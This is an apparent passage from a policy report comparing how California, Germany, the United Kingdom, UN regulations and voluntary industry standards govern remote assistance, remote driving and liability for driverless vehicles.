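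Other parts of SB 1246 apply however a company's operators work. Companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous assistance or remote driving sessions. They must send a technician immediately after a crash or when emergency officials request one, and warn local authorities when a failure affects the whole fleet. They must also send the DMV data on their response times every quarter, and the DMV must publish a summary. The capacity rule alone might not have prevented the blackout backlog, because agents fell behind on answering and a faster connection wouldn't have given them more time.

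Cities and counties will be able to sue for civil penalties when a vehicle blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The bill's author, Senator Dave Cortese, cited a car stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025, which a highway patrol officer took about half an hour to reach and move. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, published by his office, refers to about 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled during the blackout, but that figure is apparently the number of stops, since Waymo had 829 cars driving in the affected area.

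### Germany

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving makes the remote adviser a legal role. It requires a driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a blocked lane, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it.

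The vehicle must still reject a manoeuvre that would endanger people. It must also reach a minimal risk condition by itself if the radio link fails, which is close to what Brettin and colleagues recommend. Germany's detailed rules, issued in 2022, required supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as a driving licence. These requirements are much stricter than California's for assistants, though an engineering degree may not help a supervisor notice hazards on the road.

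The supervisor is not the driver but has legal duties, including assessing a proposed manoeuvre and contacting the passengers after a safe stop. This could resolve the dispute between Waymo and Koopman, because a country can hold advisers responsible for careless advice without classifying that advice as driving. An injured person also doesn't have to establish who was driving, because the vehicle's registered keeper is liable without proof of fault, up to a set limit. The keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor too.

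Remote driving falls under a separate regulation, which took effect on 1 December 2025 and allows it for a five-year trial in approved areas and with approved vehicles. The remote driver legally counts as the vehicle's driver. Vay's service fits this regulation, while a robotaxi company whose staff only approve manoeuvres would use the 2021 law.

### The United Kingdom

In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, found that existing law did not clearly prohibit remotely driving a car that is beyond the driver's line of sight. It recommended banning this when nobody in the vehicle can take over, unless the company has permission. It also recommended later creating a full licensing scheme for companies.

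The Commission also advised against remote driving from abroad, mainly because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against a driver in another country. This is a stronger reason than the extra latency, and a better network wouldn't remove it. It is a weaker objection to a remote adviser abroad if the company in Britain is responsible for the advice. The Commission thought a remote driver should not be criminally liable for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection.

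Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a different test from SAE's. A vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. Someone who watches one shuttle all day, ready to brake, would therefore prevent it from counting as self-driving even if they never touched a control. An agent who connects only when a stopped car requests help probably would not.

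For vehicles with no responsible person on board, the Act provides for licensed operators, so the duties fall on a company and not just on whoever answers a request. A 2018 law makes the insurer compensate people injured by a car that is driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This would avoid much of the difficulty Koopman describes, where a victim of bad advice has to prove a product defect. Most of the 2024 Act still needs detailed regulations, and the government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilot schemes from spring 2026.

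### United Nations rules

UN rules mostly concern the vehicle and leave the remote operator to national law. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under an amendment in force since 2022, an automated driving system meets that requirement if it complies with the technical rules and the law of the country where it operates. A country can therefore permit driverless cars without treating a remote adviser as the driver.

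UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping with a driver in the seat, so it provides no useful guidance on remote takeover. A broader regulation, drafted for adoption in 2026, also covers driverless vehicles and relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. The approval process can include testing whether a car copes when its remote link fails, but it does not license remote operators or determine whether they may work abroad, for example in Manila.

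### Voluntary standards

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's 2023 best practice is a voluntary standard for remote assistance. TÜV SÜD used it in its audit of Waymo. The British guide BSI Flex 1887 covers the human factors of remote operation more broadly, so it is relevant to remote drivers as well as advisers. It consists of recommendations, so a company cannot claim to comply with it.

Voluntary standards can still end up in law. The US Department of Transportation is developing a national performance standard for automated vehicles with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, in a three-year, $5 million partnership, according to Holland & Knight. The SAE organisation also runs the consortium behind the 2023 best practice, so the industry's distinction between assistance and driving might gain more influence over federal rules.

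California's regulations use SAE's vocabulary, and their definitions cite the 2021 edition of J3016. But a company applying to test driverless vehicles must certify that the vehicles meet Level 4 or 5 under J3016 "as may be revised", and SAE revised it in September 2026. A company whose cars stop safely but need a remote driver to get moving again could try to rely on the new wording for Level 4, and the California DMV would have to decide which edition governs.
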